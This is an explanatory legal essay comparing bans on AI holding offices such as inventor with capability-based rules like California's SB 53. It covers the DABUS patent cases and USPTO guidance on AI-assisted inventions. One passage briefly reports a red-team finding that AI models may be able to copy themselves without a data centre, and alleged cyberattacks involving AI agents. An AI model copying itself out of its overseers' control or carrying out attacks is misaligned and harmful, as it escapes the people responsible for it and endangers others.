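# Bans on AI holding formal office compared with limits based on capability

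## Two kinds of legal limit on AI

Legal limits on artificial intelligence are of two broad kinds. Some rules keep AI out of legal positions, such as inventor, company director or government minister, however capable the system is. Others impose duties or restrictions based on what a system can do or the harm it could cause, regardless of its title.

Patent law gives a simple example of the first family. In July 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for a US patent on a device for attracting attention. The form gave the inventor's first name as DABUS, the name of Thaler's AI system, and the surname as "(Invention generated by artificial intelligence)". The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused to accept it, as did patent authorities in several other countries. The USPTO's *Decision on Petition* (2020) bases the refusal on the rule that only a human being can be an inventor under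 US law. The office did not determine who or what had actually come up with the device, and the rule applied regardless of how capable DABUS was.

California's Senate Bill 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the law, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The definition does not depend on what a model is called or what post it fills. Developers of frontier models must publish certain information and report serious safety incidents to the state.

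The patent rule is a role-based ban, which keeps AI out of a legal position however able it is. SB 53 is a capability-based limit, whose duties or restrictions depend on what a system can do or the harm it could cause, measured directly or through a stand-in. "Limit" is a looser word than "ban" here, because a developer who follows SB 53 can still train a bigger model. California State Assembly staff described the law as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

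### What an office does in law

In law, an office is a position that exists apart from the person who holds it. When the US Congress set up the Department of War in 1789, it gave the duties to a "Secretary" rather than to Henry Knox, who first held the job. *Public Law as the Law of Public Offices* (Allen, 2022) describes an office as a stable social role, close to an artificial person, that a real person occupies for a time, acting in it for the community.

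Most obviously, an office confers powers. A judge's order binds people because a judge made it. Duties come with those powers. A director must act in the company's interests, and an official must consider the case in front of them. The office also identifies a person whom others can sue, remove or punish if the work goes badly.

The law also decides who may hold an office. Burazin explains in *Legal office* that the norms that create an office give its powers to a designated holder, and that the legal order usually sets qualifications for that holder, such as age, health or skill, or a procedure for choosing the holder, such as election. A role-based ban on AI adds the qualification that the holder must be human, which is the same kind of rule as a minimum age of 35.

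Inventors are not a perfect example of office-holders, since nobody appoints them. Burazin notes that some theorists extend the idea of office to private positions such as owner and trustee, and the position of inventor is at least similar. Legal consequences start from the inventor, who normally has to sign an oath or declaration.

### Natural and legal persons

A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other entity that the law treats as a person. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which includes being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ between kinds of person. Companies have a smaller bundle than humans. Temples in India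 and a river in New Zealand also have legal personhood.

The law can grant some rights of legal personhood without others, so barring AI from a role is different from denying it personhood. A company can own a patent in the United States, but US courts have held that neither a company nor a state can be an inventor. The rule that prevented the AI system DABUS from being named as an inventor therefore already excluded all other non-humans. A statute that denies AI legal personhood altogether goes much further, because it also prevents AI from owning property or making contracts.

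English law currently gives AI no legal rights or duties of its own. The law firm Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm from AI in July 2026. The statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on humans and companies.

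The law can treat a company as a person, and the usual reason for not extending this to a computer program is that a company acts only through people. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, a 1971 House of Lords case, Lord Reid said that a living person has a mind and hands but a corporation has neither, so "it must act through living persons". The US Supreme Court took the same view in its 2014 *Hobby Lobby* decision. In a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, it held that corporations, apart from the humans who own, run and work for them, "cannot do anything at all".

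Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, argues that AI differs from a company because a company's decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who built it. He thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. One worry is that people would use AI personhood to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, even though the car owns nothing. The Law Commission lists the same danger among its arguments against AI personhood, but also gives arguments in favour, chiefly that it might fill gaps where no human or company is clearly liable.

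In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues that holding developers, operators or owners responsible works only while they have real control. Once a system pursues goals and adapts by itself, their responsibility becomes "formal", detached from whoever or whatever made the decision. Brensing would let AI systems operate through companies with narrow purposes, each inside a holding company that humans control. This is a smaller break with current law than it sounds, because the human-controlled holding company carries the ultimate liability.

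### What sets off a capability-based limit

A capability-based limit needs a trigger, some fact about a system that switches the duties on. Lawmakers and companies have used three.

The most direct capability-based limits depend on the results of testing a model, for example to see whether it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. SB 53 includes a version of this alongside its computing-power trigger. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write down their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

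A stand-in is a quantity that is easier to measure than ability and that people expect to rise with it. The best-known is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. SB 53 shows why legislators like stand-ins. It instructs a state department to review the law's definitions every year and to favour ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Ability tests do badly on the last criterion because developers cannot test a model before training it.

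The third trigger is how risky a use is. If one office used a model to sort holiday photographs and another used the same model to sort job applications, only the second use would bring legal duties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts the Colorado AI Act, which targets "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" and covers the businesses that deploy them, with California's SB 53, which focuses on the development of the largest models.

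Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes the line in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to judge each case. SB 53 uses both. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, and "foreseeable and material risk", part of its definition of catastrophic risk, is a standard. Rules are easy to apply, and their predictability makes them easier both to comply with and to evade. Standards can adapt to new circumstances, but people find out what they require only when someone applies them, and the result depends a lot on who that is.

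### Judging each limit by its purpose

The two kinds of limit mostly serve different purposes, since role-based bans settle who is responsible for an act and capability-based limits are meant to reduce harm. It would be unfair to criticize the patent rule for not making AI models safer, or SB 53 for not settling who may sign a contract. Comparing how long the two kinds last makes sense only if lasting means that each continues to serve its own purpose.

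The two kinds of limit partly overlap. SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so it also partly settles who answers when something goes wrong. Some role-based bans also aim to keep human judgement in the decision itself, and that aim can fail even when a human remains accountable. For example, citizens can still complain about an official who signs whatever the software recommends, even though nobody has thought about their case.

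Events in late 2026 show why both kinds of limit matter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 finding by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. It also cites a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A ban on AI directors or ministers would not have applied in either case, because neither involved an AI holding formal office.

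But more capable systems also make it more important to know who is responsible for what they do. AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, have begun to work across organisations. Current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and was authorised to act, but Blycha and colleagues point out that these protocols cannot show who is legally responsible for it, or whether anyone validly gave it that authority.

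### How a limit loses its effect

Erosion is a rule's loss of practical effect over time, whether or not its text changes. It takes four forms, and the examples here are invented:

- Formal change is erosion by repeal, amendment, postponement or reinterpretation of the rule. A parliament that barred AI from acting as an arbitrator lifts the bar when a backlog of disputes builds up.
- Nominal compliance is erosion in which a human holds the position on paper while an AI does the work or makes the decision. A surveyor signs two hundred AI-written valuations a day and opens none of the files.
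- Avoidance is erosion in which people reach the forbidden result through another legal form or another jurisdiction. A family whose country forbids AI trustees moves its trust to an island that allows them.
- Outdated measure is erosion in which the quantity a rule measures stops tracking the ability or danger it stood for. A city licenses only delivery robots heavier than 50 kilograms, and then a manufacturer builds a 30-kilogram one that hits pedestrians just as hard.

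Amending a legal limit does not always weaken it. If California raises or lowers its computing threshold to keep covering the most advanced models, the law has the same effect as before.

Complying in name only can itself break the law. The USPTO told Thaler that naming a human who did not invent the device would also conflict with the patent statutes. In public administration, the Law Commission worries that officials will habitually rely on AI outputs and so, in effect, give up the discretion that the law requires them to use. People can also have good reasons to defer to AI. The Commission asks when it would be reasonable for a doctor to overrule an AI system that reads scans better than humans do. A doctor who overrules it might even be in breach of duty if the patient comes to harm. As systems improve, it will more often be sensible to defer to them, so human oversight will weaken even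 if nobody behaves badly.

Avoidance has been a concern for about a decade. Brensing summarises an exchange between two legal scholars. Bayern argued in 2016 that autonomous systems could in theory establish limited liability companies in the United States, because the rules for forming one do not explicitly require a human agent. LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and conduct illicit business. If Bayern is right, a ban on AI directors would still leave at least one way for software to run a company.

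Only capability-based limits can suffer from an outdated measure, because a role-based ban doesn't measure anything. California's legislators anticipated this problem in the opening findings of SB 53, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

Judging how a limit has fared requires knowing what it forbids or requires, what it is for, what pressure AI progress puts on it, and what happened. The purpose is often the hard part. SB 53 opens with a list of the legislature's reasons, but the patent statute has only the word "individual", and the court decisions that the USPTO relied on were about companies and states, so readers have to infer the purpose of the ban on AI inventors. The evidence on what happened is also uneven. Repeals and amendments leave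 a public record, but nominal compliance leaves paperwork that looks normal, so evidence of it has to come from other sources, such as lawsuits, audits, or figures on how many decisions one person signed in a day.

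## The DABUS cases on naming an AI as inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built and owns DABUS (Device for Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). He has asked patent offices and courts around the world to accept it as an inventor, and nearly all of them have refused. In October 2018 he applied in Britain for a patent on a food container, and in November for one on a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency. His American applications covered the same two designs, and in September 2019 he filed an international application that let him pursue them in other countries.

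Thaler could have named himself as the inventor without objection from the British Patent Office, but he wanted a ruling. The UK Supreme Court, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), described the British applications as test cases. Thaler and his collaborators wanted to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that their owners can patent those inventions.

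He also maintained that naming himself as inventor would have been untrue. The High Court of England and Wales reproduced the statement he had filed with his British forms in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). He accepted that a person might count as the inventor of something a machine produced, for example by writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing its data skilfully, or spotting which output was inventive. He said he had done none of this, and that DABUS had received only general training in the field, come up with the designs independently, and itself identified them as new and important.

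### The American ruling on "individual"

After the US patent office refused the applications, a federal court in Virginia upheld the refusal. Thaler appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which also upheld it in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Judge Stark wrote that the court only had to apply the definition in the statute and did not need to inquire into the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter.

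The Act does not define "individual", so Stark turned to an earlier decision about a different statute, in which the Supreme Court held that the word means a human being unless there is some indication that Congress intended otherwise. Stark found no such indication in the Patent Act. The Act uses "himself" and "herself" for an inventor but never "itself", and it requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. The court did not decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, but it noted that Thaler had signed the statement himself, supposedly on DABUS's behalf.

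Thaler pointed to a section of the Act under which "whoever invents" something may obtain a patent, since "whoever" in US statutes normally includes companies. Stark replied that the same section makes patents subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that shutting out AI would make a patent depend on how someone had arrived at the invention, which the Act forbids. The court answered that this provision concerns whether an invention is obvious, not who can be an inventor.

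Stark said the reasoning in the earlier American rulings against companies and states did not depend on their being groups. If it had, the rulings would have left room for a single machine. The US Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal in April 2023, World IP Review reported. The Federal Circuit did not decide whether people who invent with the help of AI can get patents, but the US patent office has since issued guidance on the question.

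### The British ruling on owning the machine

The British Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". The definition doesn't use the word "individual", and Thaler argued that a deviser need not be a person. The five Supreme Court judges who heard the case unanimously rejected this argument.

Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, relied on the structure of the Act. It allows a patent to be granted to the inventor, to someone who already had a right to the invention when it was made (usually an employer), or to a successor of either, and "to no other person". Each route starts with an inventor who is a natural person, so a company can own a British patent only if it can trace its right back to a human inventor.

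Thaler also argued that he was entitled to the inventions because he owned the machine. He relied on accession, the rule by which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. Kitchin replied that accession covers physical property produced by other physical property, whereas DABUS had supposedly produced ideas for new devices. Since DABUS was not an inventor, Thaler also had nobody through whom he could claim.

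Recognising DABUS as an inventor would not have been enough to give Thaler the patents. As the British hearing officer pointed out in 2019, DABUS had no rights to transfer and no power to transfer anything. In the United States, Thaler had tried to solve this problem by filing a document that assigned all of DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself. A system that allowed AI inventors would also need a rule about who gets the patent.

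### Rulings in other countries

Thaler's best result in court was in Australia, where a single judge of the Federal Court held that an AI system could be an inventor. According to a commentary from York University in Toronto, the judge reasoned that an invention requires no particular mental state in its inventor. The full Federal Court soon reversed the decision. The High Court of Australia then refused to hear the case, which ended the application there, according to Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*.

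South Africa is the only country to have granted a patent that lists DABUS as the inventor, according to Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs dream of being an inventor*. Its patent office checks only that an application meets basic formal requirements, and nobody there examined whether an AI can be an inventor. The grant is therefore weak evidence that South African law accepts AI inventors.

The European Patent Office refused Thaler's application in January 2020 and dismissed his appeal in December 2021. Germany's Federal Supreme Court also requires a human inventor, but in June 2024 it allowed Thaler to name himself and add that he had prompted or caused DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected a version that named him but added that DABUS had created the invention, because that cast doubt on whether he was the inventor.

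A Swiss court went further in June 2025, holding that Thaler was an inventor because he had influenced DABUS by providing data and training and had recognised its output as an invention. Both courts kept the rule that inventors must be human, but they made it easier for the person responsible for the AI to qualify. Naming that person may be a more practical way to patent AI-generated inventions than naming the AI.

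Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled in January 2025 that only inventions with a human inventor can receive patents. AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* reports that the court also rejected an ownership argument like the one about the cow and calf, because DABUS was not a tangible thing that Thaler could own in the relevant sense. The Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese organisation that follows software law.

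The Canadian case is still undecided. Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board says AI cannot be an inventor* reports that Thaler claimed he was entitled to apply as DABUS's "legal representative". The board rejected the application in 2025, a decision Sookman (2025) called unsurprising. Thaler has appealed to the Federal Court. According to Bennett Jones' *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*, he argues that the patent commissioner froze the meaning of "inventor" in the past, and he seeks declarations that DABUS is an inventor and that he owns any intellectual property it creates. Bennett Jones expected a hearing in the second half of 2026. The appeal was still pending in June, when DWW, the firm of Thaler's Canadian lawyer, announced a talk about it.

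Thaler has also gone to court over copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* he sought US copyright for a picture that he said an AI system had made by itself. A federal appeals court ruled against him, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). In an email, Thaler called this "a philosophical milestone rather than a defeat" (quoted in Gallaga, 2026, *A Long-Running AI Copyright Question Gets an Answer as Supreme Court*). In November 2026 the Delhi High Court took up his appeal against the refusal by India's Copyright Office to recognise DABUS as the author of an artwork (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*).

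### Thaler's attempt to name himself

On 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new inventor form for another pending British application, naming himself as the inventor. The application was a "divisional", which an applicant splits off from an earlier application to keep the earlier filing date. On the original form, he had stated that he could identify no person as the inventor.

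Thaler did not change his account of the facts. The accompanying papers still stated that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He explained that the Supreme Court's judgment had changed his understanding of the law. The Patent Office rejected the form, and in September 2025 Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy judge of the High Court, dismissed Thaler's appeal.

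Tappin accepted that the Patent Office does not investigate who invented something, but he held that it can reject a statement that is "obviously defective" on the applicant's own information. He gave the example of an applicant who names himself and a Dr X as inventors, then writes that Dr X devised the invention and that he is only Dr X's employer. The office can see the error without investigating. Thaler's form had the same problem, because his own papers identified DABUS as the deviser.

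Tappin deliberately based this reasoning only on what Thaler had filed in December 2023, because he thought Thaler might have changed his mind since the earlier forms. He was less persuaded by the claim that the law had changed. The Supreme Court had confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but it had not changed what makes a human being one.

Thaler argued that the law was unclear on how much a human must contribute to count as the inventor. He said it might be enough to have trained or designed the AI system, to have set it to work, to own it, or to be the first person to see the value of its output. He cited the German and Swiss rulings in support. Tappin found them interesting but noted that they were made under different legislation, and he declined to decide the question. Thaler also lost on timing, because the earlier application had legally lapsed before he filed the divisional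 application.

### Candid and silent applicants

Thaler also complained that the office was punishing him for being open. He said an applicant who named themselves as inventor and did not mention AI would have met no objection. Tappin replied that this was "no doubt correct".

At the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked the Patent Office's barrister, Stuart Baran, whether the office could have objected if Thaler had named himself as inventor from the start. Baran said it would have done nothing: "We don't check the electoral roll." The office does not ask whether the named person was the real inventor, or even whether that person exists.

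Two people with the same AI-generated invention can get opposite results in Britain, depending on what they tell the patent office. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) described Thaler as a victim of his own honesty and asserted that others are "certainly" filing applications that name a human for inventions an AI created. It gave no examples, which would be hard to find because an application that conceals the AI's role looks like any other. Applicants do have a clear incentive to conceal it, since they can comply nominally by entering a person's name that nobody checks.

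Silence can cause trouble later. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), summarises a warning from the US law firm Nixon Peabody that companies accused of infringing a patent may increasingly defend themselves by arguing that it has no human inventor. If the owner's records show that an AI conceived the invention, a court could cancel the patent. The firm warns that even one claim without a human inventor could bring down the whole patent, including claims to which people did contribute. (A claim is a numbered statement of what the patent covers.)

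The risk in Britain may be smaller. The judge who first heard Thaler's case in 2020 thought that a patent could be revoked for an error about the inventor. But in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss concluded from the history of the 1977 Act that only someone disputing ownership can challenge who was entitled to the patent. If an AI did all the inventing, there may be no one to dispute ownership.

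### The argument for recognising AI inventors

A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Thaler told the Federal Circuit that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage both innovation and disclosure. The people who pay for and run AI systems respond to incentives, even though DABUS does not, and without a patent they have more reason to keep an invention secret. Nixon Peabody advises companies to consider trade secrecy when an invention has no clear human inventor. Critics of the British ruling told ITPro that it could hold back AI innovation in the UK (*Supreme Court ruling on AI patents could hinder UK's future AI ambitions*).

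The Canadian board took the opposite view of the bargain. According to Mondaq's *AI inventor coming to Canada*, it held that the patent system exists to encourage human ingenuity and that including AI would be a "radical departure". Judge Stark called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and found no support for them in the record. The incentive argument is a reason to allow patents on AI-generated inventions, but a legislature could do that by giving the patent to the system's owner or user without calling the AI an inventor.

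The argument from honest records is a better reason to name the AI. If DABUS did what Thaler says, an accurate patent register would list DABUS instead of Thaler. Under the present rule, applicants do better by making the inaccurate entry, as Thaler's 2025 defeat showed. A duty to disclose AI-generated inventions could also fix this, and Tappin suggested that someone might consider one. But it would work only if applicants could disclose the AI's role without losing their patents.

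One can also argue that inventing does not require a human mind. This was roughly the view of the Australian trial judge, and Lord Justice Birss made a related point in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021). To be patentable, an invention must not be obvious to an imaginary skilled person. The real inventor's thoughts are irrelevant to this test, so courts could apply it to a machine's output as easily as to a human's.

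Birss agreed with the other two judges that DABUS could not be an inventor, but dissented on what the Patent Office could do about Thaler's application. Under the law before 1977, applicants had to name the inventor and, if they had acquired their rights from someone else, file that person's written consent. A government committee recommended scrapping this in 1970, partly because the office could not check the answers. Birss read the 1977 Act as requiring only that applicants state who they genuinely believed the inventor was. Because Thaler had done so, Birss concluded that the application should proceed, and that granting a patent would not mean the office endorsed Thaler's claim to own it.

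The lower-court judge had compared Thaler to an applicant who names their cat as the inventor. Birss thought this unhelpful, because the office could reasonably suspect that such an applicant wasn't serious, whereas nobody had suggested that Thaler was dishonest. Lord Justice Arnold, in the majority, thought that Thaler's sincerity could not make the form valid. IPWatchdog's *DABUS Defeated Again* (2021) quotes him calling Thaler's answer "a legal impossibility". When the case reached the Supreme Court, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys agreed with Birss, but Kitchin agreed with Arnold. Kitchin wrote that the office had no facts to investigate, because it had assumed that Thaler's were true, and on those facts Thaler had no right to a patent.

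Most judges who rejected Thaler's claims said that whether to allow AI inventors was not their decision. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing wrote in the Court of Appeal that Parliament did not have thinking machines in mind in 1977, and that it would have to amend the Act if it wanted patents for their inventions. Kitchin agreed. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court also called for legislators to debate the question carefully. Leaving the decision to legislatures is reasonable, because someone would have to decide who owns the resulting patents. But until a legislature acts, an invention that really has no human inventor cannot validly receive a patent in these countries.

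### Whether DABUS's abilities mattered

None of the rulings against Thaler in Britain or the United States depended on what DABUS could do. The American patent office did not challenge his account, so the Federal Circuit took it as given. In the British case, Kitchin wrote that whether DABUS had created the inventions had "never been investigated". Both courts assumed the facts most favourable to Thaler, including that the machine had worked autonomously.

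Advances in AI therefore give courts little direct reason to change the rule. Kitchin acknowledged that rapid advances might make the policy questions more important, but they did not affect his reading of the Act. In the German ruling and the 2025 English one, what DABUS had supposedly done did matter, but only as Thaler described it, and the independence he claimed for it counted against him. The more of an invention an applicant credits to the machine, the less a human inventor can have contributed. As AI systems do more of the inventing, more applicants will have a reason not to mention the AI's role.

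## The human contribution required for an AI-assisted patent

A patent application that names only a person still raises the question of whether that person did enough to be the inventor. This is the question that matters for most people who use AI in research, since they would never try to name the AI as an inventor. The Federal Circuit left it open in *Thaler v. Vidal*, and the US patent office has since answered it twice, in February 2024 and November 2025.

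### What counts as conceiving an invention

In US patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", wording that comes from an 1890 treatise. The idea must be so clear that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. A person who only carries out the idea, a step lawyers call "reduction to practice", is not normally an inventor.

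A person can know what an invention should do without yet knowing what it is. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) cites a 2018 case about a dog harness whose cord had to connect to the dog's toes. One person, Verhoef, recognised the problem, but another, Lamb, proposed the solution, so Verhoef was not the sole inventor.

Prompts often state only a goal. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an AI to propose a mechanism that resists rotation during installation. A dated copy of that prompt proves which problem the engineer was working on, but not that the engineer had solved it.

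Chemistry is harder because inventors may be unable to predict whether a compound will work. To conceive a compound, an inventor needs to know its structure and have a way of making it. In unpredictable fields, courts sometimes hold that conception is complete only once an experiment succeeds, so testing can be part of inventing.

### The 2024 guidance

The office wrote its first guidance under an executive order from President Biden. It acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them. An invention made with such help could still be patented, but only if a human also made a significant contribution.

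To decide what was significant, the office borrowed a test for joint inventors from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*. Under the Pannu factors, each person must:

- contribute in some significant manner to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
- make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant when measured against the whole invention; and
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

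A person who fails any one of these requirements does not qualify as an inventor. The office applied the test even to someone who worked alone with an AI and had no other human to share the credit with.

The office also gave some principles for AI. Someone who only presents a problem to an AI may not be an inventor, but someone who constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution can be. Recognising the value of the output is not necessarily enough, especially if that value would be apparent to anyone with ordinary skill. Training an AI to solve a specific problem can count, but merely owning or overseeing one does not. According to WilmerHale (2024), the office also published two worked examples, one about a part for a remote-controlled car and one about a compound for treating cancer.

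Each claim in the patent needed a significant contribution from at least one human. The office told examiners to reject any claim where the evidence showed otherwise, and reminded them that they could demand information if they had reasonable doubts. Applicants had to disclose evidence that an AI had made a contribution they were presenting as their own.

The patent office gave a reason for requiring a human contribution, although the patent statute gives none. It wrote that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity and that it wanted to avoid "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". On this view, the human-inventor rule both identifies a first owner and keeps some inventions free for everyone to use.

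### The 2025 guidance

In November 2025 the USPTO, under its new director, John Squires, withdrew the nine-page guidance and replaced it with two pages. The *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. AI systems may "provide services and generate ideas", but they remain tools of the human who conceived the invention. The Pannu factors now apply only when more than one human is involved, so someone who works alone with an AI must meet the ordinary conception test.

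As written, the 2025 test can be harder to meet than the 2024 one. In 2024 it was enough for a person to contribute significantly to the conception. The 2025 test is whether the person knew "all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature that the claim specifies. If the AI supplied one of those features, it is unclear whether the person conceived the whole invention.

The office does not say what should happen then. It cites older cases, including an 1853 decision about Samuel Morse, in which inventors drew on books and other people's ideas without losing their rights. An applicant could argue from these cases that an AI's suggestion is no different, but the inventors in them conceived their inventions themselves, with help. Someone who reads a complete solution on a screen also ends up knowing every feature of it, but has not formed the idea. In a 2010 case cited in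 the office's earlier guidance, a court held that taking over another's invention and appreciating it was not conception.

Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law did not change between the two documents, because both rest on the same court decisions. They think the new administration wanted examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents.

### A chemist and ten molecules

Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a particular protein. The AI proposes ten, she makes and tests them, and she patents the one that works best.

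If her prompt only named the protein and her tests were routine, she probably does not qualify as an inventor under either guidance. She presented a problem and reduced the AI's solution to practice, which matters under the 2024 guidance, and she had no particular molecule in mind until the AI gave her one, which matters under the 2025 guidance.

She has a better case if nobody could have predicted which of the ten would work, because her experiments might then have completed the conception. The 2024 guidance cites a scientist who found 292 sequences with an automated database search and then ran experiments showing which tumours produced a certain protein. A court held in 2020 that he was a joint inventor of a cancer treatment based on this work. The 2025 guidance does not discuss experiments of this kind, but the court decisions still apply. But this argument will get weaker as AI improves,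 because if the AI can reliably predict which molecule will work, the chemist's tests only confirm its prediction.

A more specific prompt also helps. Suppose she designs the core of the molecule, works out where it should bind to the protein, and asks the AI only for a side group to complete it. Under the 2024 principles, this looks like a significant contribution. Under the 2025 test, the wording of her claim may matter. If the claim specifies the AI's side group, it includes a feature she did not think of, although she could reply that finding a suitable side group took only ordinary skill.

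In the alert that 商傳媒 summarised, Nixon Peabody recommends keeping specific prompts as evidence of the human contribution. Its example of a good prompt gives the AI genetic data from particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet stated conditions. If the prompt is vague, such as a request for any possible therapy in all cancer data, the firm would want proof of creative selection or testing afterwards.

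Perhaps the chemist's contribution was choosing among the ten candidates. According to IPWatchdog, someone who can explain why one candidate works and the others do not has in effect described the invention, while someone who cannot has done much less. This is a lawyer's interpretation that no court has confirmed, and it is generous, because she could work out the explanation after the AI had supplied the answer. It also depends on evidence about the unsuccessful candidates, which companies tend to discard.

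Finally, she could change the molecule. Kim (2026), in *When AI drives discovery*, suggests that researchers could attach a fatty acid to an AI-designed peptide (a short chain of amino acids) so that it lasts longer in the body, and then patent the modified version. Kim argues that the change need not be inventive by itself, because the AI's contribution can make the molecule new and non-obvious as long as the human's contribution gives the patent a human inventor.

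This might not have worked under the 2024 guidance if the change was minor compared with the whole molecule. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 requirement that a person conceive every feature. Even if it works, Kim acknowledges, the original molecule stays unpatentable, so competitors could still use it unless another patent blocked them. Kim nonetheless advises companies to build human decisions into drug development, even if this takes more time. The rule changes what people at these companies do, but their contribution may be small compared with the AI's.

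### What examiners check

In all these versions, the chemist would probably get her patent if she named herself as the inventor and didn't mention the AI. Under both sets of guidance, examiners presume that the people listed on the application are the real inventors. The 2025 guidance requires them to reject applications that list an AI as an inventor, but has no instructions for a claim that no human conceived.

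The 2025 text makes nominal compliance easier because it leaves out the check on each claim, the reminder to disclose an AI's contributions, and the passage on examiners' power to ask questions. The underlying duties remain because they come from regulations that the guidance did not change. Akopyan (2026) explains in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* that information revealed through the use of AI can trigger an applicant's duty to disclose, but the use itself does not.

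The practical difference may be modest. Even in 2024 the office said that applicants "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship", and it did not expect its guidance to change that significantly. An examiner reading a normal-looking application had little reason to use the power to ask about inventorship.

The rules for foreign applications show how easy it is to comply on paper. Applicants often rely on a previous foreign filing to secure an earlier date. The US office refuses this if the foreign application names an AI as the only inventor. If it names both a person and an AI, the applicant just lists the person on the US form. In 2024 the person listed had to be someone "who significantly contributed to the invention", but in 2025 this changed to whoever the application identifies as the inventor.

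### Challenges in court

The human contribution is mainly tested when a patent owner sues or someone challenges the patent. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* advises accused infringers to consider using discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, to find out how the inventors used AI. Chat logs could provide that evidence. Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, point to a copyright case in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations.

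The challenger still has a hard job, because courts presume that a patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence that it is not. IPWatchdog notes that a challenger cannot prove the named inventor did not conceive the invention if the records are too thin to show who did. This gives companies a reason to keep poor records, but they may later need proof of who invented what, either for a buyer or licensee or in a dispute over whether one applicant took an invention from another.

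Knowingly naming the wrong inventors is more dangerous. In Kim's hypothetical case, an AI designed a peptide, chose a use for it and planned the tests. The company that patented the peptide knew this but named its founders as the inventors. If a generic drug manufacturer challenges the patent, a court could find that the company deceived the patent office, which would make the patent unenforceable. That finding requires proof of intent to deceive, and a thin record is not enough to prove it.

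### The warning from *Fortress Iron*

Nixon Peabody's warning that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent relies on *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, which the Federal Circuit decided on 2 April 2026. The case did not involve AI. Fortress owned two patents on cable railings. Two of its own people had developed the design with help from Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, who worked for a quality-control company in China, but the patents named only the two from Fortress as inventors.

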